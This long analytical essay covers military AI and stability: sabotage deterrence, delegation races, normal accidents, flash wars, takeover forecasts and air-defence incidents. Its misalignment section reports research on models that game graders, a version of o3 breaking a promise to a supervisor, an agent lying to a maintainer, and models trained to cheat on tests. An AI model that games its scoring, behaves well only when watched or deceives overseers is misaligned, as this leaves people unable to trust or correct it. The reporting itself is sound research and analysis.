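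Suppose China learns that an American company is about to let a huge number of AI agents design their own successors with no people involved. The United States might dominate China if the project succeeds, and both countries might be in danger if the company loses control, so Chinese leaders have a reason to stop it either way. They could start with a cyberattack on the training run, then sabotage the data centre's power supply, and threaten missile strikes as a last resort. If American leaders expect this, they have less reason to let the project begin. Hendrycks and Khoja think such threats are feasible because the data centres are very large and produce too much heat to be easily put underground, and because most AI companies have lax security.

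Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas sabotage would stop a project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja say sabotage therefore requires neither a secure second strike nor proof of who was responsible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites the sabotage of the German, Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes as precedents. These cases offer limited reassurance, since North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway and Germany was already at war with its saboteurs. None of them shows how a major nuclear power would react to such attacks in peacetime.

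Critics doubt that states would know when to act. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney think a state could advance gradually without ever giving its rival a clear reason to strike. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as a red line. They distinguish it from the AI-assisted research that companies already do, but a company could move gradually from one to the other. Hendrycks and Khoja add that vague threats can work too, since the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. However, a rival can easily refrain from attacking a power grid, while AI companies routinely improve their models and could cross a vague line without meaning to.

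Even if the line were clear, a rival would have to see someone approaching it. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to notice and respond. Their reply fails if progress is much faster or if rivals can't see it.

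Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND doubts the threat itself. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He fears that each side would watch the other with near paranoia and might start a war over a misreading. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race would create these dangers even without their strategy. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. Their reply is fair about the source of the danger, but it doesn't show that open threats of sabotage would reduce it.

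The two camps give opposite advice about protecting data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening them in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse and defend its AI infrastructure so that nobody is tempted to strike first. Frelinger and Mueller also favour resilience, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (2026). They regard the belief in an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage as a driver of the race and a security risk for the United States.

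Oscar Delaney later tried to put numbers on the proposal. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, he gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he thinks it 60 per cent likely that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, 60 per cent likely that the United States would back down. Together, these give about a 25 per cent chance that all three would happen. These are one analyst's judgments, but the first two alone imply a 42 per cent chance of attacks that cause such a delay. A government that hopes to use its lead to make AI safe would have to plan for attacks during that time.

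## The case that rivalry and speed wear control away

Hegseth is willing to accept some loss of control in return for speed. Other writers argue that armed forces could lose control without anyone choosing to, even if their AI does exactly what its designers intended. Each government would prefer to keep people in charge but fears that a rival's faster machines would beat its own people, so each hands over more decisions than it wants to.

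Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the first American directive, has made this argument for a decade. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he concludes that accidents with autonomous weapons are inevitable over a long enough period, and that armed forces should combine human and machine judgment wherever they can. The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer go further in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). They expect such weapons to spread easily, drive an arms race and make crises more likely to turn into wars. They want a legally binding ban, and cite a proposal by the International Committee of the Red Cross to require meaningful human control over the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets.

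### The security dilemma of delegation

In a security dilemma, one state's attempt to make itself safer makes its rival less safe. The rival responds, and both may end up worse off. The usual example is an arms build-up, but the same can happen when states delegate decisions to machines.

Suppose the American and Chinese navies patrol the same strait with armed drone boats, and on both sides a person takes 30 seconds to approve an attack. China then lets its boats return fire within two seconds without human approval, purely as a defence. American officers now face boats that could fire many times before the first American approval comes through, so they drop the approval step too. The two navies are again equally fast, but both have lost the 30 seconds in which someone might have noticed that the "attack" was a flare from a fishing boat.

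According to Altmann and Sauer, Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would let machines make lethal decisions only where events move faster than people can react, as in cyber or electronic warfare. But he conceded that a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines" might force it to reconsider. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) quotes a blunter version, in which Work asked how the country would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that decided faster, even if badly.

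A bad decision made quickly can beat a good one made slowly, but only in some kinds of fighting, such as when a salvo of missiles is incoming or two swarms of drones meet. Scharre doubts that this is true against infantry, because a person can approve a shot in much less time than an attacker needs to run across a field. Many homing missiles already fly to their targets unaided, so having a person approve the target first is often only a small disadvantage. The pressure to hand decisions to machines is therefore greatest where both sides' machines are already fast.

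The belief that speed is decisive may create the pressure even if it is false. CNAS warns that leaders who think war has entered an era of machines could hasten that era, especially if they don't understand the limits of AI. It expects similar pressure on software that advises commanders, and on testing. If each side fears that the other will field a new system first, both may cut their trials short. CNAS calls this a "race to the bottom" on safety. It cites Germany in the Second World War, which diverted money from proven technologies to jet engines and ballistic missiles that did not mature until after the war. Even so, CNAS considered talk of an AI arms race overblown in 2021, when military spending on AI was still modest.

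Altmann and Sauer think a country that delegates first would not keep its advantage for long. Autonomy is mostly software, which rivals can copy or steal, and much of the hardware is civilian. By 2017 the price of lidar, a laser sensor used in driverless cars, had dropped from five figures to a few hundred dollars. If Altmann and Sauer are right, the first country gains only a brief advantage, and every country ends up with less control.

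### A race in which safety costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute modelled how competition can reduce safety. They focused on a race to build the first very powerful AI, but said the model could apply to other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. If it works, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If it causes a disaster, everyone gets 0. When *e* is 1, a team considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster.

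Suppose two such teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and both know it. If the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.8, it scores 0.1, and the weaker team can overtake it by choosing 0.4, which scores 0.2. The stronger team then cuts its safety to 0.6 and leads again with 0.3. The two keep undercutting each other until the weaker team abandons safety and scores 0.6. The stronger team now has to cut its safety to about 0.3 to win, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. It would also have won if both teams had chosen complete safety, with no chance of disaster.

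Less enmity (*e*) makes the race safer. If the teams' capabilities differ by *d*, the weaker team can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *d*, where *s* is the stronger team's level. Winning is then worth at most *s* − *d* to the weaker team, while letting the stronger team win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when *s* = *d*/*e*, so at that level the weaker team gains nothing by cutting safety to win. With *d* at 0.3 and *e* at 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. Both teams would still do better if they agreed on complete safety. But if the stronger team kept such an agreement, the weaker one could win by choosing a level just under 0.7, so the agreement would need enforcement.

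These figures are for one pair of capabilities. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues also give the average probability of disaster when both teams' capabilities are random. That average depends on what the teams know.

| Conditions | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
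| *µ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The first column is the easiest to derive. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/*µ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e*. But with two teams it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds *x* to the risk of disaster, an average loss of *x*/2. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *µ*/(2*e*), which is one half in the first row. In the second row capability varies more, so cutting safety is less likely to change who wins, and the danger falls. Adding a third team would raise the danger in the first row to 67, 75 and 75 per cent.

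In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the race is more dangerous when teams know about their own or each other's capabilities than when they know nothing, because a team that knows it is weak, or knows its rival is close behind, takes more risks. Openness about capabilities may therefore fail to calm rivals. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that trust and agreements could let teams avoid the race to the bottom. For that, each team would need to know about the other's precautions.

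The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not estimates of any real danger. The most important assumption is that safety always reduces speed. But some precautions make a weapon more reliable, which armies want anyway. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) reach a similar view in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, which discusses smaller wars. They think the pressure to deploy unsafe AI depends on how much safety reduces performance, and on whether that loss outweighs armies' preference for predictable systems.

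The model also assumes a single race in which the loser gets no second chance. That may fit a race for superintelligence, but armies field many systems over many years and can often recover from coming second. They can also learn from small accidents, but the model includes only a final one.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

Competition gives armed forces a reason to remove delays, but the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" explains why delays can be valuable. The theory concerns systems that are complex, so their parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure quickly leads to the next. Perrow argued that serious accidents in such systems may be rare but are bound to happen eventually.

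The standard example, which Scharre retells from Perrow, is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. The reactor shut down automatically but still needed cooling. A relief valve then opened to let out steam and stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. They eventually managed the accident, and no one died.

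A Patriot air defence battery had a similar accident during the invasion of Iraq. After another battery had shot down a British aircraft, crews kept their systems on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April 2003 a battery falsely detected an incoming ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the system to "ready" as a precaution, either not knowing or forgetting that it was in automatic mode, and it fired at once. The interceptor killed the pilot of an American F/A-18, and investigators never established why it had homed in on that aircraft. No single step had to be fatal, but the system fired too quickly for the crew to correct the misunderstanding.

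A rival school studies "high-reliability organisations", which run dangerous technology for years with few accidents, such as the US Navy's submarines and nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), these organisations defer to experienced people whatever their rank, study their failures, and can move authority up or down the hierarchy as the situation demands. Moving authority in this way answers one of Perrow's main worries, that tight coupling calls for central control while complexity calls for decisions by the people closest to the problem.

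The navy's record shows that complex, dangerous operations can avoid frequent accidents, but it is weaker evidence about rival autonomous forces. A carrier's crew can practise a landing thousands of times on equipment it knows well. A unit that receives a new AI model every few months has less time to learn how each one fails, and it can't rehearse with the enemy's software. Scharre points out that everyone at a nuclear power plant wants it to run safely, whereas an enemy looks for ways to make a weapon fail.

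*Machine Failing* argues that both schools start too late, because they study what happens after a system enters service. It cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions that affected safety came at the concept stage. Contractors often write military software to a fixed specification, and its users can't try it until changes have become expensive. An army engineering psychologist who tested an early Patriot interface recalled that an insect landing on it could change the settings, yet the army fielded it. The late software fix at Dhahran in 1991 also fits the paper's argument. Specialists had given the fix low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

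This explanation suggests that safety and speed are not always opposed. *Machine Failing* favours quick rounds of development in which soldiers try out early versions, and finds some support for this in the software used during the Kabul airlift of 2021. Delivering software faster could therefore make it safer, provided developers use the time to listen to the people who operate it. Speeding up combat decisions by removing those people brings no such benefit.

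### The flash crash and the "flash war"

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes, then recovered much of it. In the regulators' account, the trouble began at 2:32 pm, when a fund manager's program started to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to make up 9 per cent of all trading in the contracts, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised trading volume, so the fund's program sold even faster into a falling market.

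According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. Twenty-eight seconds later, the exchange's software paused trading in them for five seconds. Buyers came back and prices began to recover.

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, disputed the program's importance, saying the fund made less than 5 per cent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. CME had an interest in showing that its market worked properly, but others also doubted the first explanation. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market that day. Scharre thinks several causes probably combined, as in other normal accidents.

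Scharre fears that two opposing autonomous forces could behave like the trading programs. Rivals don't show each other their software, so neither can test how the two sets of programs will interact. The programs may also react faster than people can intervene, and an enemy who works out how a program behaves can provoke it. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms of drones close together during a political crisis. One program mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and attacks at once, because a swarm that waits may be destroyed. The other swarm then faces a real attack, and the two countries may be at war even though both programs followed their instructions.

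Scharre called this possibility a "flash war" in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He thinks machines will take several decades to dominate large-scale combat, if they ever do. No military case is publicly known, so the analogy shows how a flash war could happen but not how likely it is.

The analogy fails because war has no equivalent of the trading halt that ended the crash. An exchange can stop all traders at the same moment, so nobody loses by pausing. In war, Scharre writes, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'", and Foreign Policy (2018) likewise observes that battlefields lack circuit breakers, the automatic halts that stock markets use. Exchanges can also cancel trades made in error, while the sinking of a ship is irreversible.

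Physical limits make the battlefield safer than financial markets in one respect. A trading program can place thousands of orders at almost no cost, but a drone has to fly to its target and soon runs out of munitions. Two swarms might destroy each other in minutes, and then people would have to decide whether to launch more. The greater danger is that they would make that decision believing the other side had attacked on purpose.

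Armed forces could try to build their own circuit breakers. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania recommends them for military AI. Elsa Kania's *Great Power Competition and the AI Revolution* (2017) proposes that the great powers explore them and perhaps commit to them jointly. A breaker on only one side is risky, but it would be less risky if it stopped only attacks and left missile defences running.

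Scharre thinks a person in the loop can serve the same purpose, because a mistaken attack can't lead automatically to the next one. His example is C-RAM, which protects American bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Its software tracks the incoming rounds and marks off the airspace around friendly aircraft, and a person confirms each target before the gun fires. The army kept that person even though there is little time to react, so fast threats don't always require full automation. But Scharre also counted at least 30 countries with similar defences that can be set to fire without human approval.

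### Weapons that states have declined

Critics of this pessimism can point to militarily useful weapons that states gave up or limited. CNAS notes that the United States and the Soviet Union appear to have held back on neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before they became common in any army. Both superpowers had good reason to want missile defences but limited them, partly because false alarms had made both sides worry about an accidental nuclear war. Perrow himself recommended abandoning systems whose potential for catastrophe was too great for their benefit.

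Officers may resist delegation too. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that senior American officers strongly believe people should stay in the loop. Armies also want reliable weapons, as Horowitz points out, so an army that expects its drones to start an unwanted battle has a reason to hold them back whatever its rival does.

Of these precedents, missile defence is a better comparison for autonomous weapons than blinding lasers. Blinding lasers were easy to give up because armies had many other ways to disable soldiers, whereas the superpowers accepted limits on missile defence even though it was valuable. But missile defence relied on large radars, which were much easier for a rival to see than a change in software. Kania doubts that major powers would accept limits on capabilities they consider critical. Altmann and Sauer think states with autonomous swarms would be unlikely to agree to keep those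 swarms apart, because they would lose too much military capability. Sauer argues in *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) that regulation is still imperative because the strategic and ethical risks outweigh the military benefits.

Even when both sides wanted limits on the new weapons of the industrial age, those limits often collapsed in war, though not always, according to CNAS. Limits on delegating decisions to machines could collapse faster than limits on hardware. A country that has given up a type of missile needs time to build it again, but one whose drones need human approval might remove that requirement with a software update on the first day of a war.

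## The case that nobody can yet control the most advanced AI

Horowitz trusts armies to test their weapons, Hegseth fears that AI will be adopted too slowly, and Scharre fears that rivals will delegate too much to it. All three mostly consider machines that either work as intended or break down. Other researchers think the decisive danger is misaligned AI, which could pursue a goal that nobody chose, and do so very effectively. If such a system were far more capable than people, neither the United States nor China could control it, and it would matter little which of them had built it.

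### How a model can learn the wrong aim

Developers train advanced models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program called a grader scores the result, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is only a stand-in for what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. Because the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, the program learned to run right rather than to seek the coin.

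Suppose an army trains a model to plan air strikes and scores each plan by the number of targets that damage-assessment software lists as destroyed. The model might learn the goal of destroying targets or the goal of getting them listed as destroyed. Both goals earn the same score as long as the list is accurate. In a war, a model with the second goal might choose targets that burn visibly over more important ones.

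Højmark and colleagues call a model a reward-seeker to the extent that it acts on what it believes the grader rewards. They expect reinforcement learning to encourage this, because working out what the grader rewards helps with almost every task. More varied training may not prevent it, because a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader rewards earns the same score as a model with the intended aim, so training does not correct it.

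### An experiment with false beliefs

Since scores can't distinguish the two kinds of model, Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of fake news articles, academic papers and memos that they had generated. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred a certain style of code and OpenAI leaders who preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy used the style in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap in the grader's favour would be 50 percentage points. The researchers used documents because a capable model might disbelieve preferences that were simply stated in its instructions, or suspect a test.

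Researchers applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's model o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users and developers. When the conflict in the documents was between users and developers instead, the gap changed much less.

To test honesty, the group also had the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then gave it a programming task that it couldn't complete without the tool. The group's full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

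| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it learned from the documents. It became honest once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished.

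The experiment tested one older model, without the safety training that OpenAI adds before release, and mostly on programming. On two of the four main coding tests, the trend towards the grader was weaker or unclear. Breaking a promise to finish a task is also much less serious than resisting the model's owners. But the result weakens the case for relying on weapons trials. A reward-seeking model might behave well in all 30,000 of them because it expects a grade, and behave differently when it thinks nobody is scoring it.

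### Three risks of a race for superintelligence

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race for superintelligence between the United States and China could lead to war over a shifting balance of power, domination by the winner, or loss of control over a misaligned AI.

War could start because AI is harder to measure than a stock of missiles or aircraft. Rendall and colleagues consider present measures of its abilities imprecise and often wrong, so each side might expect to win. Fear of a rival's runaway progress in AI, which underlies deterrence by sabotage, might also lead to an attack. They find it hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking over research that looks harmless, and the political scientist James Fearon has argued that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. But leaders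 who wrongly fear a first strike may still be quick to attack in a crisis.

At most one country can win the race to superintelligence, and a decisive lead might let it dominate all the others. Americans could not be sure that their country would win. Even if it did, their own freedom would not be assured, because Rendall and colleagues point out that a monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator at home.

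Losing control of a superintelligent AI would threaten the winner of a race to build it as much as the loser. The AI could pursue any aim better if it had more resources and power and nobody could switch it off. It could harm people without being hostile to them, for example by using resources they need. Besides the pressure on safety that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, Rendall and colleagues expect a race to encourage secrecy and let the least cautious developer determine the outcome. If five projects each accepted an independent 10 per cent risk of losing control, there would be about a 41 per cent chance that at least one did.

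No state gains when a rival loses control of superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues want governments to share methods for aligning AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because a method that makes a model follow orders more reliably also makes it more useful in war, while permissive action links don't make a warhead more powerful.

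### The case for wanting a human enemy

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) apply similar reasoning to less advanced systems. They suggest that the best form of arms control might be for each country to insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their forces. American leaders can prefer Chinese officers to a machine that pursues military objectives without compassion, even if they don't trust those officers.

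In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, distrusted the system and declared a false alarm. The satellites turned out to have mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. Petrov's judgment may have saved American lives. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether a military AI could ever permit such disobedience, and whether anyone should build one that couldn't.

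However, a country can easily want to face a human enemy while preferring faster machines for its own side. The proposal would help only if each country accepted the limit it demanded of the other.

People could also lose control without anyone deciding to remove them. Fujimoto and Benz borrow the term "gradual disempowerment" for this. Commanders will find AI faster than people and perhaps cheaper, and refusing to use it may look irresponsible. Suppose software drafts all of an army's operational plans, supervised at first by officers who spent 20 years writing their own. Those officers retire, and their successors have only ever edited the software's drafts. The successors still sign every plan, but they would struggle to write a different one or notice a subtle flaw.

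Fujimoto and Benz see a similar danger in software that monitors hospital reports and wastewater for signs of an outbreak, if it replaces the varied experts on whom biosecurity depends. This could happen even if the software followed its instructions perfectly, but it would also remove the experts best able to notice if it didn't. The change might be too slow for anyone to detect in time, and researchers still lack a formal definition that would let them measure it.

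### How military use could make misalignment worse

A misaligned model in an ordinary company would have to obtain money, computers or allies before it could do great harm, but one built into an army's targeting or cyber operations would already have access to weapons. Governments will also ask for AI that expands their own power, and Rendall and colleagues think this could be catastrophic even if the AI obeys.

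Secrecy would keep most outside researchers from testing a military model, and two rival armies that found the same fault might never tell each other. But secrecy could also make the model harder to steal, and a stolen model might end up with a government that took fewer precautions.

Armies also want to deceive their enemies. To plan a feint, a model has to work out what a hostile observer expects to see and then show it to them. The same skill would help it satisfy an inspector from its own side. Højmark and colleagues provide indirect evidence that bad habits learned in one task can carry over to another. After another organisation, Redwood Research, trained a model to cheat on programming tests, its average gap in the grader's favour on a simple question of coding style rose from 33 to 86 points. A second model's gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Neither model learned to deceive an enemy,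 and a military model might learn to treat enemies and inspectors differently.

### The warnings of November 2026

Paul Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. When he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*.

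*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue goals and "call the shots", and that a president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

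A week later he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent, stressing that he spoke as a private citizen (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). A steady 10 per cent a year would add up to only 27 per cent over three years. The coin-flip estimate would therefore imply faster development or a growing danger, and Christiano did say that much of the risk lies further ahead.

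Some of his reasons concern training. He and Hinton argue in Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) that developers reward models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the scoring. Christiano gave the example of a British government test in which a Claude agent lied to a software project's maintainer. He also cited the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

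*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports an expert's view that AI might go from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. He doubts that governments could respond in time. A system that resisted control could recruit human allies, and the public might not know whether to blame the AI, a company or the government.

Christiano thinks it would be especially dangerous if American officials concluded that further development was unsafe after an adversary had already obtained the technology. They would then have to continue work they considered dangerous or stop while the adversary went on. He wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks could take six to 12 months. He admits that few people share this view.

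Hinton said that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. He argued that being intelligent is very different from wanting what people want. He compared a person supervising a much more intelligent machine to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". But adults, unlike young children, can oversee work they don't understand by having other experts check it, as ministers do with nuclear physicists. This method depends on the checkers being independent, and copies of one AI model would not be.

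Both men know the technology well. Their forecasts are still personal judgments, and there have been no past takeovers against which to check them.

### Narrow weapons, isolated networks and disputed forecasts

Most weapons in service use narrow AI, which does a single task. The software in a Phalanx gun can fail badly, but it can't plan against its owners, and the tests and rules that Horowitz defends are sensible remedies for its faults. The objection that military AI is narrow is weaker for staff work, where American forces have already used a frontier model to generate targets in Iran. Fujimoto and Benz expect partnerships between defence contractors and AI companies to bring such models into more military tools.

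Armed forces also keep their most sensitive networks separate from the internet, so a model there could not easily copy itself to outside computers, though in 2008 a flash drive carried malicious software into classified American networks. But the model's advice has to reach commanders to be of any use, so even an isolated model, if misaligned, could do harm through the officers who trusted it.

Forecasts of an AI takeover depend on four disputed steps. AI has to become far more capable than people, have lasting aims that conflict with theirs, seek power to pursue those aims, and defeat attempts to stop it. If each step has a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones happen, the chance of all four is 66 per cent; at 50 per cent each, it is 6 per cent. The experiments on reward-seeking suggest that training can produce an unintended aim, which supports part of the second step, but they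 provide little evidence for the others. Chin and colleagues complain that even writers who discuss loss of control at length often don't define control, which makes their claims harder to assess.

Fearon asks how anyone can define superintelligence if nobody can yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that something hard to conceive of can still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. They also cite Rose Hadshar's review from the same year, in which she found it hard to be very confident that such AI poses a large existential risk, or that it poses none.

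Rendall and colleagues think governments should act even if they consider the danger unlikely, because the possible loss is so great. Hegseth could make the same argument about defeat by a rival. A government that prepares for the worst case still has to judge which disaster is more likely, and whether slowing down to avoid one would raise the chance of the other.

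## Do human supervisors control the systems they supervise?

Rules that keep a person in or on the loop assume that the person will notice a mistake in time to stop it. The best public evidence on this assumption comes from inquiries into air defence crews who shot down aircraft that were no threat. Their systems predate modern AI, but the crews, like officers who now work with AI, had to decide quickly whether a computer's picture of the world was right. The inquiries are American and British, and no comparable one from China or Russia is publicly known.

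### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Military aircraft also used the airport, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar with computers that track targets and guide missiles, detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away. Seven minutes later Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key. Two missiles destroyed the plane, which had about 290 people on board.

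The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the data Aegis had recorded with what the crew remembered.

| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | A code that civilian and military aircraft both use | Also a military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
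| Altitude just before firing | About 12,000 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. An operator selected the airliner on his screen as it left Bandar Abbas, but his code reader stayed set to the airport's distance until he moved it by hand. He didn't move it for almost 90 seconds, and it may have picked up a reply from a military plane on the ground. He announced a possible F-14, and nearly everyone accepted this. When one officer jumped up and said the plane might be commercial, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

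Rogers knew about the aircraft for roughly three minutes and 40 seconds, while also dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun. He told his superior that he meant to fire at 20 miles, and the superior agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. Rogers let it pass 20 miles without firing. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before his decision, a petty officer reported that the plane was descending. The senior air defence officer beside Rogers could have checked this on his own console, but he passed the report on instead. The officer testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

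Navy medical experts suggested that the petty officer had unconsciously made the data fit his conviction that he was tracking a fighter. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a different explanation. The computer had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and given the old number to an American jet far away. Rogers asked about 4474, and the crew correctly told him that 4474 was descending.

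The investigators had ruled out a mix-up of tracks only because no other aircraft shared the airliner's new number. According to their log, within about two minutes of the firing an operator on the Vincennes briefly selected the aircraft that had been given the airliner's old number, 4474. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew reported for the airliner, so the later explanation is plausible. If it is right, stress was less to blame than the computer's reuse of a number people still remembered.

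The investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data, so blind trust in a machine doesn't explain his decision. But the system's design did make it harder for him to see the truth, because the large screens in front of him couldn't show altitude in real time. Crews also had standing guidance to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner was a suspect from the start.

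Trust in the machine had more effect on another ship, USS Sides, which was about 18 miles away. Its captain judged that the aircraft was no threat. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he took it for an airliner but said nothing because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture. Rogers's superior couldn't correct the mistake either, because he had no usable live data link and based his approval on what the Vincennes had told him.

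The general in charge of Central Command said he would correct the guidance on labelling tracks from Iran. The investigators recommended showing altitude on the large screens, making the code reader follow the selected aircraft, and training crews with simulated civilian traffic. They finished within weeks, so their report lists proposals and doesn't record what the navy installed. They also found no negligence and said Iran shared the blame. These findings deserve less weight than the recordings because the armed forces were judging their own officers.

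### The Patriot batteries of 2003

In the Patriot case, the crew did believe what the machine showed. Late on 22 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

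The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado had about a minute to decide, and they broke no rule. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, but it would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world. The investigators thought the criteria should have been based on the known threat from Iraq.

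The battery crew's check was also weaker than it looked. The computer had already counted the lack of a reply as a sign of a hostile missile, so the query mostly repeated that evidence. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the aircraft's crew didn't know about. The battery could have queried a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew saw less of the surrounding airspace than other units did.

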